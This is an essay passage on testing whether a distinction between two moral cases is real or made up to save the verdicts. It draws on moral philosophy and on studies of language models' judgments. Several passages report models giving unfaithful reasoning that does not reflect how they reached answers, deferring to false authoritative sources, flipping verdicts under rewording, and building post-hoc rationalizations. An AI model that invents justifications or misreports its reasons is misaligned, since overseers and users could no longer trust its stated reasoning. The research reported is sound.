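They also tested whether any single feature, a learned pattern in the model's activations, could predict a factor. In the smallest model, the same feature best predicted both "the information could be reverse-engineered" and "the defendant reverse-engineered it". A curator would want to keep a similar distinction, between what a patient could have refused and what she did refuse. The shared feature doesn't prove that the model confuses the two reverse-engineering factors, because the model has many other features it can use.

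The study shows that information about a factor is present inside the model, but not that the model's answers depend on it. The researchers leave that question for later experiments. If a model's answer cites the soup and ignores the written refusal, information about the refusal may still be present inside the model.

### When there is nothing to argue from

A curator who asks a model how two cases differ needs it to say when they don't differ in any way that matters. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, built an automated test of this kind of restraint. They had models write three-step legal arguments in which one side cites a precedent, the other responds, for instance by distinguishing it, and the first replies. They concluded that models must get much better at following instructions about what not to do, especially at abstaining when they should,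 before lawyers can rely on them for substantive argument.

This finding is about legal arguments, where each side is expected to argue. But a model asked to reconcile two verdicts is also being prompted for an argument, and if it seldom abstains, it will usually give one.

Models are also less likely to withhold judgment when the prompt asks them to choose a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, asked four models to judge everyday quarrels. When the prompt contained only the story, 21% of the responses assigned no blame or gave only advice. When the prompt listed the possible verdicts, that fell to 2% or less, even though one of the options was to give no verdict.

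A model can also follow a precedent that it ought to distinguish. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) compared how models handle legal and medical sources. Verified sources reliably helped in medicine, but in law the models had trouble telling useful citations from misleading ones. They also tended to rely on authoritative but false information over what they had learned in training.

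That result complicates the more favorable finding that GPT-4o followed precedent rather than sympathy in the war-crimes appeal. Posner and Saran, who call the model a formalist judge, tried several ways of prompting it to behave more like a human judge, and none worked.

Indifference to sympathy is useful in a curator's assistant because it makes the assistant less likely to invent a distinction for a likeable defendant. But the experiment measured whether a precedent changed the decision, not whether the model could recognize a precedent that didn't apply. A model that defers too readily to precedent would make the opposite mistake from drawing a spurious distinction. It would help the carer in Case B because Case A allowed a hidden tablet, despite the written refusal.

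### Defending contradictory answers

Some experiments test whether models keep to one standard without being asked to reconcile their answers. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,834 pairs of factual questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", in which one answer should be yes and the other no. They put each question separately to 15 leading models, ten times per model, and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

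One pair concerned a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the river was south of the salt flat, it answered no in 198 of 200 tries, and in the printed example it reasoned correctly that India is in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it still answered no in 126 of 200 tries, and in the printed example it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The model applied a sensible standard to the first question but dropped it for the second, where the same standard would have required a yes.

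Switching arguments like this is similar to drawing a spurious distinction. In other pairs, models changed the facts instead, for example by giving the same film two different release dates.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model was at least 50 percentage points more accurate on one version than on the other, and its errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42% for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 6.54% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Models trained to reason at length had far lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% (two of 4,834 pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason for longer raised its rate slightly, because it began to invent grounds for an answer where it had previously declined to give one.

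Arcuschin and colleagues think the models often lean towards an answer first and then build an argument for it. They admit they haven't proved this, since rewording a question might also change which facts a model recalls. As evidence for their view, they report that they could partly detect the leaning in the model's activations before the reasoning began.

"Help" in Case A and "refuse" in Case B can both be right, unlike two answers of "no" about the river. The low rates therefore show that good reasoning models are consistent about geography and release dates. They don't show whether the models are equally consistent about how much a family tie or a carer's pay should count, and the evidence on moral disputes is less encouraging.

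De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, used a test called ELEPHANT, part of which presents the same personal conflict from each party's point of view. Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, sided with the narrator in both versions 45.3% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier work in which other models did so nearly half the time.

If a repository took its verdicts from such a model, some of the conflicts between them would involve two accounts of the same quarrel. A curator could still find differences between the accounts. Perhaps the husband wrote one and the wife the other, or only one mentions the dog. But any distinction based on these differences would be spurious, because both accounts describe the same events.

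### Irrelevant details and irrelevant wording

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether a trivial detail can change a verdict. They collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. A language model rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three of the rewrites were surface edits: removing one sentence, changing an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or adding an irrelevant sentence. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged who was at fault.

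Surface edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts. Some changes are expected by chance, because a model doesn't always give the same verdict on the same text. When the researchers ran each unedited post three times, the verdicts differed for 8.3% of posts on average. They conclude that the effect of surface edits is largely within this random variation.

The comparison makes the models look slightly better than they are. Three runs have more opportunities to disagree with one another than one new run has to depart from the usual verdict, so chance alone should change fewer than 8.3% of verdicts. Even without this correction, surface edits changed more of GPT-4.1's verdicts (7.3%) than its noise figure (3.9%) would explain. But a removed sentence may sometimes have mattered, so this doesn't prove that the weather influenced any verdicts. Overall, the models seldom treated a trivial detail as a weighty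 one.

This is good news for anyone who uses a model to judge cases one at a time. But a curator with a clash shows the model two cases with opposite verdicts and asks what separates them. A model that would have ignored the soup when judging Case B might well mention it when asked how the two cases differ.

Changes in how a story was told affected verdicts much more than trivial details did. Retelling a post in neutral first or third person, without the forum's vocabulary, changed 24.3% of verdicts, although the conflict stayed the same.

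In one post, the narrator had tried to talk an anxious girlfriend out of a cup of tea because caffeine made her anxiety worse. The original post ended by asking whether this was wrong, and three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced the question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," those three models blamed the narrator instead. DeepSeek's explanation was that the narrator had tried to influence the girlfriend's decision rather than respect her autonomy.

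That is a legitimate reason to blame somebody, but the narrator had done the same thing in the original post, so it can't explain why the verdict changed. The missing online mode in Yao and colleagues' refund experiment failed as an explanation for the same reason. The narrator's defiance was arguably a relevant new fact, but the explanation didn't mention it. A curator who found both versions in a repository would see conflicting verdicts and a plausible reason for one of them, with no warning that the reason applied equally to the other.

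Across all the rewrites, the models changed verdicts of "no one at fault" 54.0% of the time and verdicts of "the other person is at fault" only 8.9% of the time. Clashes are therefore likely to be most common among cases where blame is unclear, and many may come from unstable verdicts rather than differences between the cases.

### Reasons before and after the verdict

In the experiments with Chinese judges, writing reasons before deciding reduced bias. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, asked language models for reasons before a decision in some prompts and after it in others. They used 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it can save only one of two people or groups. A separate model sorted the reasons into consequentialist ones, which appeal to outcomes, and deontological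 ones, which appeal to duties and rights.

The share of consequentialist reasons exceeded the share of deontological ones by 5 percentage points when models reasoned first and by 23 points when they decided first. Where the groups differed in size, models also saved the larger one more often if they reasoned first (about 79% of the time) than if they decided first (about 64%).

The models that decided first saved the larger group less often but appealed more often to outcomes. These findings can both hold because an outcome can be something other than the number of lives saved, such as a doctor's future contribution to society. Samway and colleagues suspect that models that decide first rely on associations from their training and then construct a justification. In support, they found that a model's reasons were generally a better predictor of its tendency to save the larger group when it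 gave them before deciding.

The experiment can't show whether the later reasons were rationalizations, because the correlations are between models and the two sets of reasons were given for different decisions. But it suggests that a curator learns less from a difference a model names after seeing the verdicts than from one it names beforehand.

Even so, asking for reasons first does not guarantee a better verdict. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiment, it changed 22.8% of verdicts on the unedited posts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, changed 22.5%, even though this adds no reasoning. Much of the effect of "explain first" may therefore come from changing the format of the task. Reasoning models also changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar comparison.

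A model can also agree with people about a verdict for a different reason. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) gave 500 short moral questions to human annotators and seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority human verdict 88% to 89% of the time. When people and models judged an action wrong, they also chose from a list of ten principles, including harm, promise-keeping and respect.

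The researchers measured the overlap between two lists of principles by dividing the number of principles on both lists by the number on at least one. On everyday moral questions, the average overlap was 0.42 between two people, 0.35 between a person and a model, and 0.69 between two of the three leading models. The gap between people and models is real but modest, because people differ so much from one another. The models' agreement with one another is a greater concern for a curator who asks three of them for a second opinion, since all three may give the same ground.

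When a model distinguishes between two cases, its reason matters as much as its verdict. It might agree with "refuse" in Case B only because the carer would be deceiving the patient, which is equally true of the son in Case A. A curator who checked only the verdicts would miss this error.

Machidon and colleagues treat a model's stated reasons as claims to inspect, without assuming that they caused the verdict. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), an audit of models' legal reasoning, similarly cautions against treating a citation as sufficient evidence that a model reasoned from the source. A model that names Case A in its explanation may not have relied on it.

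Estimates of how often models report their real reasons also depend on what counts as a faithful explanation, so a single figure means little without that definition. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases in which something in the prompt had influenced a model's answer. It rated 74.4% of the explanations as faithful when it searched for telltale phrases, 82.6% when it added language models as judges, and 69.7% when it used a stricter judge that required the influence to play a real part in the stated reasoning. For one model, the last two methods differed by 30.6 percentage points.

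### Training a model to argue well

If models weigh differences badly, one remedy might be to train them to argue better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues tried this with Gemma-4 4B. They extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that the two duties in each dilemma, as formally encoded, conflicted. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared its arguments in pairs, and the training rewarded the winning arguments.

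By one common measure, the training worked. Reversing the order of the two options in ambiguous moral questions changed the model's verdict 14.3% of the time before training and 6.6% of the time after. The model's advice also became much more direct.

Training did not improve the model's judgment. It still took the narrator's side from both perspectives 44.0% of the time, barely less than before. It accepted the assumptions built into a user's question in 7.5% of posts, up from 5.2%, and its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples made it even more consistent, with verdicts changing only 2.1% of the time, and it took the narrator's side from both perspectives only 26.8% of the time. But with those examples it accepted the user's assumptions in 29.0% of posts.

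De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to start from is whatever the prompt already assumes. A request to explain the important difference between Case A and Case B assumes that there is one. They didn't test such a request, and they trained one small model, once in each configuration, so a larger model might be less likely to accept the prompt's premise. Still, their result is a reason not to choose a curator's assistant by its consistency alone.

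The trained model used the same confident style whichever ethical theory it had to defend. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their method could therefore produce persuasive rationalizations for a verdict chosen in advance. For example, a curator determined to keep both verdicts could get a confident defence of the soup rule from such a model.

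## How can one test whether a difference carries moral weight?

A fluent defence of the soup rule proves very little, because a model or a good lawyer can write one for almost any rule. The curator has to examine the difference itself. The relevance test has four steps:

1. Name the value or interest that the difference affects.
2. Change that one feature, keep everything else the same, and judge the case again.
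3. Carry the feature to unrelated cases and see whether it matters there.
4. Ask whether it is heavy enough to reverse the verdict, and whether it points in the direction claimed.

Moral philosophers have used steps like these in a long debate about whether killing someone is worse than letting them die. The main objections to these steps come from the same debate.

### Name the value at stake

In *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, Rachels (1975) described how doctors at the time treated babies with Down's syndrome. Some were born with a blocked intestine, and the parents and doctor sometimes decided against a simple operation and let the baby die. Those without the blockage lived. Rachels thought this was absurd. If the baby's life was worth preserving, the need for a simple operation was no reason to end it, and if somebody thought it was not, a clear intestine didn't change that. The blockage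 affected who lived only because doctors believed that they could let a patient die but must never kill one.

The distinction between soup and yoghurt fails in the same way. The woman's health justifies deceiving her with both foods or with neither, unless one of them spoils the tablet. Her health is the only interest that the choice of food could affect.

The written refusal affects the woman's control over what other people put into her body. The carer's pay affects whether someone accountable is looking after the patient. Male and female patients have the same interest in protection from deception. The reviewer who thinks women need more protection can name that value, but has no explanation for why a woman's interest in it would be greater.

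Naming an important value is too easy a test of whether a feature carries moral weight, unless the curator also explains how the feature is connected to that value. Woollard's *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* gives an example. The philosopher Warren Quinn argued that people's bodies belong to them only if their rights against harm take priority over other people's rights to be helped. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that one could equally well divide rights into those concerning the upper half of the body and those concerning the lower half, and give one set priority. She thought the rationale for that would be no worse than Quinn's.

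Woollard tries to explain why the difference between doing harm and allowing it matters morally. Someone who does harm intrudes on the victim, whereas a duty to prevent harm puts the rescuer's body or property at somebody else's disposal. If people own their bodies, they need protection from both, and a moral difference between doing and allowing harm provides it. This argument is disputable, but it is the right kind of explanation, and nobody could give a similar one for the upper half of the body. The written refusal needs much less explanation, since the woman had already decided against what the carer wants to do.

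### Change one feature and judge again

Rachels compares two invented cases. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath and makes it look like an accident. Jones has the same motive and the same plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head under if necessary. Rachels thinks Jones behaves no better than Smith, even though Smith kills the boy and Jones only lets him die, and concludes that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

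The cases must match in every respect except the difference being tested, because otherwise one can't tell which difference made the judgments differ. Kamm (2024), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, compares such cases to scientific experiments. A philosopher constructs a case in which one principle permits what another forbids, and the judgment about the case then counts against one of the principles.

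Case A and Case B differ in four features, so they are two of 2^4 = 16 possible cases. Changing just one feature of Case A or Case B gives eight of the other fourteen. The verdicts below seem reasonable given the regulator's advice, though a reader may disagree with some.

| Feature | Case A with only this changed | Case B with only this changed |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's sex | Mother, not father: help | Man, not woman: refuse |
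| Food | Soup, not yoghurt: help | Yoghurt, not soup: refuse |
| Who asks | Paid carer, not son: help if the care team agrees | Son, not paid carer: refuse |
| Written refusal | Father once forbade it: refuse | No refusal on record: help if the care team agrees |

Only the written refusal reverses the verdict in both columns. The row about who is asking shows why it helps to start from both cases. In Case B, the written refusal determines the verdict whoever asks, so a curator who varied the carer's pay only in that case would conclude that pay never matters. In Case A, the carer's pay changes the kind of help the assistant should give.

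Changing only one feature of a case is hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Scott Hill's objection that Rachels's pair contains a second difference. Jones can either kill the boy or let him die, but Smith cannot merely let him die, because the boy isn't in danger until Smith attacks him. Hill adds a third case, in which a man finds his cousin already drowning and kills him when he could have let him die. Hill judges this man worse than both Smith and Jones, and thinks the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

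A curator who replaces the son with a paid carer changes more than the pay. The carer may have access to medical notes the son has never seen, and she has a team to consult. Wording can be another hidden difference, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva showed with retold forum posts. If a language model judges the cases, the curator should edit only the words that state the feature.

### Campbell and Kumar's model

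Campbell and Kumar, the philosophers on whom Paulo draws, built this kind of comparison into a model they call *moral consistency reasoning*. They intend it as a description of how people actually resolve clashes between their moral judgments and as advice on how to do it. Paulo sets out its five steps using Singer's pond:

1. A person reacts quickly to both cases, and feels a duty to the drowning child but not to the starving one.
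2. On reflection, the person notices that the cases are similar and the reactions are not, and suggests a difference, such as distance.
3. The person checks whether distance seems to matter in itself. If it doesn't, the inconsistency becomes uncomfortable, and the person wants to resolve it.
4. The person either gives up the less tenable reaction or proposes another difference, for example that many other people could feed the starving child.
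5. If the person proposes another difference, somebody describes a new case without that difference, and the process starts again.

Singer tests whether the presence of other potential rescuers matters by adding idle bystanders to the pond case. Both the drowning child and the distant child now have other potential rescuers, so this can't be the difference between the two cases. Someone who still thinks the passer-by must wade in can therefore no longer use it to justify treating the distant child differently. The distinction survives only if the bystanders' presence removes the passer-by's duty, which would mean that each member of a crowd may let a child drown to avoid ruining a suit.

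The same test works on the medication cases. If the curator proposes the soup as the relevant difference, a colleague can put the woman's tablet in yoghurt instead and keep her written refusal. The verdicts are still "refuse" for her and "help" for the father, so the soup does not explain the clash. If the curator proposes the written refusal and the colleague removes it, the assistant may help in both cases and the verdicts no longer clash.

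Sometimes a fact can test a difference without a new case. Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, imagine somebody who objects to cruelty to dogs but eats meat from factory farms. When a friend points out the inconsistency, the meat-eater suggests that dogs are especially intelligent. The friend then tells a story about how intelligent pigs are. Intelligence may well matter morally, but it can't distinguish the cases if pigs are as intelligent as dogs.

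### Paulo's demand for a norm

Paulo accepts the model as largely correct for pairs of similar cases but thinks it covers too little. It can reveal that two judgments are inconsistent, but most moral problems involve a single case. It also doesn't help Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose in occupied Paris between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Both choices seemed right to him, but he was not judging similar cases inconsistently.

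He therefore asks that whoever resolves a clash also state a more abstract norm that yields the result, much as a court's decision has a ratio decidendi, and use it in later cases. For the medication cases, the norm might be that one may hide a medicine from a patient who needs it and cannot decide about it, unless the patient forbade this while still able to decide. Under this norm, the daughter with the soup gets help, but the carer of the man who forbade hidden medicine does not. A curator who preferred the soup rule would have to add "unless the food is soup" to the norm, which would make the exception visible to everyone.

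The norm is likely to go beyond the evidence for it. In the wartime example, Paulo suggests that Marius's mother ends up with a rule that a family may take a risk to help somebody in unprovoked danger, as long as there is a considerable chance of helping without sacrificing the family. Comparing Jan with Marius did not establish that last condition, because the risk was the same in both cases. But Paulo treats such norms as tentative. When one seems not to fit a new case, he would go back to the circumstances of the original case, including those the norm left out.

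### Carry the feature elsewhere

If a difference matters for a general reason, it should matter in other cases too. DeGrazia and Millum illustrate this in *Methodology* with the principle that people act involuntarily if something external causes them to act. An offer of a reasonable hourly rate might cause somebody to take a tutoring job, but taking it is surely voluntary, so the principle needs revision. One revision restricts it to external causes that the person does not endorse. Another adds "unless they want a tutoring job". Both deal with the counterexample, but the second is *ad hoc* because it predicts almost nothing about other cases. The first applies to many other situations, any of which might show that it is wrong.

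Adding "unless the food is soup" is the same kind of repair as the one in the tutoring-job case. Slipping a sleeping pill into a dinner guest's food is equally wrong whether the food is soup or yoghurt, and so is serving either with peanuts in it to someone who has said they are allergic. The curator would have trouble finding any other deception in which the choice between soup and yoghurt mattered.

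Earlier instructions matter in many situations. A man going to a party gives a friend his car keys and tells her not to return them, whatever he says later. A lifelong vegetarian writes that nobody should feed him meat if he develops dementia. Most people would agree that these instructions count for something, even if they disagree about how much the vegetarian's should count once he has dementia and wants to eat meat.

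Payment also matters in other cases. For example, a paid lifeguard who ignores a drowning swimmer breaks a duty that a sunbather doesn't have. This suggests that payment gives the carer extra duties, such as consulting her team, but it doesn't suggest that payment makes hiding the tablet wrong.

The step is too lenient as stated, because the patient's sex also matters in some unrelated cases. For example, a woman may reasonably ask for another woman to wash her. The curator has to test the feature together with the value it supposedly affects, by looking for cases where being a woman strengthens somebody's claim not to be deceived. A bank that misleads its customers about its fees wrongs the men as much as the women, so the patient's sex fails this version of the step.

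### How heavy is it, and which way does it point?

Even a relevant difference may be too light to reverse a verdict. Suppose the reasons for helping in Case A outweigh the reasons against by a margin *m*. A new feature that counts against helping with weight *w* reverses the verdict only if *w* exceeds *m*. Nobody can measure either quantity, but a curator can vary the patient's need for the medicine, which changes *m*, and see when the verdict changes.

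If the woman in Case B would die tonight without the tablet, some people would hide it despite her written refusal and others would not. Either way, her refusal outweighs the much smaller benefit of one more blood-pressure tablet. The carer's pay could reverse a verdict, if at all, only for something like a vitamin pill, where there was barely enough reason to deceive anybody.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn measured the strength of a right by how much it takes to override it. His example is the right to keep people out of one's home. The police can override this right more easily than ordinary citizens can, so it is weaker against the police. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is, if anything, worse than one by a neighbour. A curator should therefore ask whether the assistant may help, not how badly the person asking would be behaving, because the two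 questions can have different answers.

The difference must also support the verdict it is meant to explain, as Lamond's condition requires. Soup would fail this condition even if it ruined the tablet, since the carer could use yoghurt. Unlike the written refusal, the carer's pay could support either verdict. Her training and her employer's rules are reasons to trust her more than the son, but she may also have a dozen other patients waiting, which is a reason to trust her less. A curator who cites her pay in support of "refuse" has to explain why the second consideration is stronger.

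### The objection from context

The main objection to this procedure is that a feature may matter in one setting and not in another. If so, changing it in one pair of cases, or looking for it in a few unrelated ones, can make a real distinction look spurious.

Woollard describes two cases about a mountain rescue worker who is driving Alastair and Bryan to hospital for life-saving treatment. In one, a boulder is rolling towards Charlie, who is trapped on the hillside. Stopping to free him would take so long that Alastair and Bryan would die, so the worker drives on. In the other, the boulder is blocking the only road, and the worker clears the road by pushing the boulder towards Charlie. Charlie dies and the two patients live in both cases, but driving on is clearly permissible and pushing the boulder is not.

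If a single pair could settle whether a feature matters in general, the bathtub pair would prove that the difference between doing and allowing harm never matters, and the mountain pair would prove that it does. Shelly Kagan used contradictory results like these in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) to argue that the inference from one pair to all others is invalid. He thought the inference assumed that each feature contributes a fixed amount and that the status of an act is the sum. A curator who compares *w* with *m* makes the same assumption if they carry *w* unchanged from one case to another.

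Kagan asked why the moral effects of different features should be added and not, say, multiplied. If a feature multiplies the force of another consideration, it has no effect where that consideration is absent, just as doubling zero gives zero.

A feature can even change direction. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, discusses a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. Made-up numbers show the problem:

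| | Happy | Unhappy | Effect of happiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous person | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Vicious person | −3 | −1 | −2 |

No fixed value for happiness can produce both rows. Brown argues that this refutes only a naive kind of addition, which counts overlapping parts of a situation twice. If one divides the situation more carefully, the parts can add up. But the part that improves the first row is then "happy, if virtuous", which can have a different value from "happy, if vicious". So even if the values add up, a finding about one pair of cases may not hold for another. A curator who found that happiness improved the first row would still not know whether it improved the second.

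Other philosophers have reached similar conclusions. Frances Kamm defends a Principle of Contextual Interaction, which says that a property can have a different effect in one context than in another. Jonathan Dancy's *holism about reasons* is the view that a reason for something in one situation may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. In *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, Dancy considers Derek Parfit's puzzle about adding extra people to a population when their lives are worth living but worse than everyone else's. Parfit calls the resulting inequality a bad feature, but says that inequality produced in this way doesn't make the outcome worse.

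### A case where soup matters

An invented case shows how a curator could go wrong. A woman with dementia found a tablet in her porridge last month, and since then she has eaten nothing but soup. She needs the medicine and has left no instructions. Her carer asks how to hide the tablet in the soup, and the verdict is "refuse", with advice to ask the prescriber about another form of the medicine. If the woman tastes the tablet, she may stop eating altogether.

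This verdict clashes with the one in Case A, and the curator attributes the difference to the soup. A colleague tests this by swapping the foods. Replacing the father's yoghurt with soup in Case A leaves the verdict at "help". Replacing the woman's soup with yoghurt leaves the verdict at "refuse", because soup is the only food she still trusts and hiding a tablet in yoghurt she won't eat would be pointless. Soup also makes no difference when somebody slips a guest a sleeping pill. The colleague concludes that the distinction is spurious and changes the verdict in the woman's case to "help", so the assistant explains how to hide the tablet in her soup.

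The colleague would have avoided this by taking the first step seriously and asking the curator what interest the soup affects. The curator could have answered that the soup is all the woman eats.

### What switches the feature on?

The best reply to the objection from context is that features may well interact, but anyone who relies on an interaction must explain what makes the feature matter in that case. Otherwise, a curator could defend any distinction by saying that it matters only in the case at hand.

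The account is easy to give for the woman who eats only soup, and it produces a better description of the difference. She differs from the father because her carer wants to use the only food she still accepts. This difference passes the steps that soup failed. If the father had eaten nothing but yoghurt since finding a pill in his dinner, the assistant should hesitate to help his son too. The same worry arises when a parent wants to hide a bitter medicine in the only food a sick toddler will eat. In Case B, nothing suggests that the woman eats only soup or that soup would spoil her tablet, so a curator who claimed an interaction there could not give an account of it.

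The reply also reconciles the rescue worker and bathtub cases. On Quinn's view, doing harm takes more justification than allowing it. Saving two lives justifies leaving Charlie to the boulder but not pushing it at him, so the distinction affects the verdict there. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so comparing their behavior can't show which kind of act would be harder to justify.

But an account of when a feature matters doesn't prove that it matters. Woollard reports Jonathan Bennett's argument that the difference between doing and allowing harm looks trivial once it is stated exactly. On one of Bennett's analyses, the difference depends on whether most of the ways the person could have moved would have avoided the harm. Bennett thought this was obviously irrelevant. Woollard disagrees, because a duty to make one particular movement restricts a person's freedom more than a duty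 to avoid one. Their dispute is now about freedom of movement, which is easier to argue about.

Another weakness of the reply is that people may correctly notice an interaction before they can explain it. Kamm, in a passage that Paulo quotes, advises against dismissing judgments about cases merely because they conflict with a simple principle. The principle that accounts for all of them may be surprising. A curator who treated every unexplained interaction as spurious would lose some of the judgments that could have taught her the most. She could instead leave the pair unresolved until somebody finds an explanation or gives up looking.

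A curator who may cite any pair of features can also find an explanation too easily. A record with 20 details has 20 single features but 190 pairs, which gives the curator far more chances to find one that fits the verdicts by accident. The feature that supposedly determines whether another feature matters must therefore pass the same four steps. "Soup matters when it is the only food she accepts" passes, but "Soup matters when the patient is a woman" fails because it combines two irrelevant features and has no more connection to anyone's interests than either feature alone.

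The reply is therefore a rule about who must explain a distinction. It can't show that an unexplained distinction is false, but it is sensible for a repository, where other people will have to rely on what the curator records. Under this rule, the steps are also more useful than Kagan's argument might suggest. If changing a feature alone reverses the verdict, that is some evidence that the feature matters in that case, whatever it does in others. A failure to reverse the verdict is weaker evidence that the feature doesn't matter, so the curator should try a few more settings before dropping it. Philosophers still disagree about how much one pair of cases can prove, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cite defences of the method by Malm (1992) and Purves (2011).

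### Testing a biased verdict with a biased judge

Another objection is that the judgments used in the tests may share the faults of the original verdicts. The reviewer mentioned earlier thinks women need more protection from this sort of trick. If that reviewer removes the written refusal and then changes only the patient's sex, the verdict may well switch from "refuse" for a woman to "help" for a man. The patient's sex would then pass the test, by the reviewer's own judgment. Woollard says that paired cases in general can establish at most that people *treat* a difference as significant.

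Intuitions can also miss a real difference between cases. Richard Trammell compared the bathtub pair to two wines tasted after both have been mixed with green persimmon juice. Tasting the same wouldn't prove that the wines are the same, and the two men's wickedness may similarly hide a real difference between killing and letting die. A more specific question sometimes helps. Kamm asks what one could do to each man if it would bring the child back to life. She thinks it would be permissible to kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones, so the cases may not be equivalent. In the same way, a curator who feels equally uneasy about the son and the carer might ask which of them should have to get a second opinion first.

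The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* reports that judgments about hypothetical cases are also highly sensitive to arbitrary variations such as the order of presentation, even among professional philosophers. For example, most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wrong to push a large person in front of it to save five. People who have first judged the push to be wrong are more likely to condemn diverting the trolley as well. This may be confusion, but Kumar and May offer a more charitable interpretation, that people may be trying to treat like cases alike.

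On either interpretation, the earlier judgment can influence the later one. A curator who has just refused the carer in Case B may refuse again when the written refusal is removed from the case, and so conclude that the written refusal made no difference. To avoid this, different people could judge the different versions without seeing the originals or one another's verdicts.

Even the example of Jan and Marius depends on how Marius's family saw Jan, the fugitive. Paulo points out that Marius's mother could treat Jan like her son partly because he was a fellow Norwegian and so "one of us". Had she regarded him as an outsider, she might have found a difference between the two young men and looked no further. Paulo answers that somebody could then question that difference in the same way, by asking whether nationality is a good reason to hand a person over. That is right, but the check works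 only if somebody raises the question.

Someone other than the curator should probably judge whether a difference carries moral weight. *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?* reports two preregistered online experiments with representative UK samples of 814 and 1,623 people. In both, people were more likely to recognize inconsistency in other people's moral judgments than in their own. The second experiment found no sign that making people account for their judgments reduced this gap. People also spent longer reviewing other people's consistency, but the extra time explained only a fraction of the gap. Giving the pair of cases to a colleague may therefore achieve more than telling the curator to be more careful or that she will have to justify her judgment.

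DeGrazia and Millum would also discard some judgments before any testing, including those made in a hurry, in anger, or with a personal interest in the answer. They would discard the tired reviewer's refusals and a curator's judgments about a verdict she had publicly defended. This removes biases that somebody can recognize from the circumstances, but not a prejudice that a calm and disinterested reviewer has held for forty years.

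Naming the value at stake offers some protection against that kind of prejudice, because outsiders can then challenge the stated reason. Kumar and May give the example of Megan Phelps-Roper, who grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, notorious for denouncing homosexuality. She left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter questioned the inconsistencies in her beliefs. The objections came from outside the church, and she listened only because she liked the people who raised them. If everyone who examines a repository shares the same prejudice, a feature can pass all four steps and still carry no moral weight.

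## How can one test whether a distinction was made up to save the verdicts?

The process test examines how somebody came to cite soup, rather than whether soup matters. A curator can run it in five ways, all of which address the suspicion that the *reconciler*, the person or model who proposes a distinction, would have found one whatever the cases and verdicts had been. Nobody appears to have tried any of them on a moral case repository. Some closely resemble experiments on moral opinions or legal arguments. The rest come from hiring research, scientific practice and work on whether language models explain themselves truthfully.

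### List the relevant features before seeing the verdicts

The curator shows someone Case A and Case B without their verdicts and asks which few features should affect the answer, and in which direction, before revealing the verdicts. If the person has already listed the written refusal as a reason against helping, they can't have chosen it to reconcile verdicts they hadn't seen. If they bring up soup only after seeing the verdicts, they may well have added it for that purpose.

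Scientists do something similar when they *preregister* a study, which means recording their predictions before they collect the data. When a second team repeats an experiment and gets a different result, defenders of the original result sometimes distinguish the two experiments by appealing to a "hidden moderator", a difference that nobody had thought important before. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020) find such appeals generally unpersuasive, but they think a moderator can be very informative if researchers predicted it and then demonstrated it.

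Hiring experiments suggest why it matters whether people choose their criteria before or after seeing the cases. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an experiment in which undergraduates chose between a man and a woman for police chief. Some read that the man was streetwise and the woman well educated, and others read the reverse. On average they favoured the man either way. The bias shrank when they had to decide which quality mattered more before they saw the applicants. The choice was hypothetical, and Tierney and colleagues warn that a worrying number of published findings have failed to replicate.

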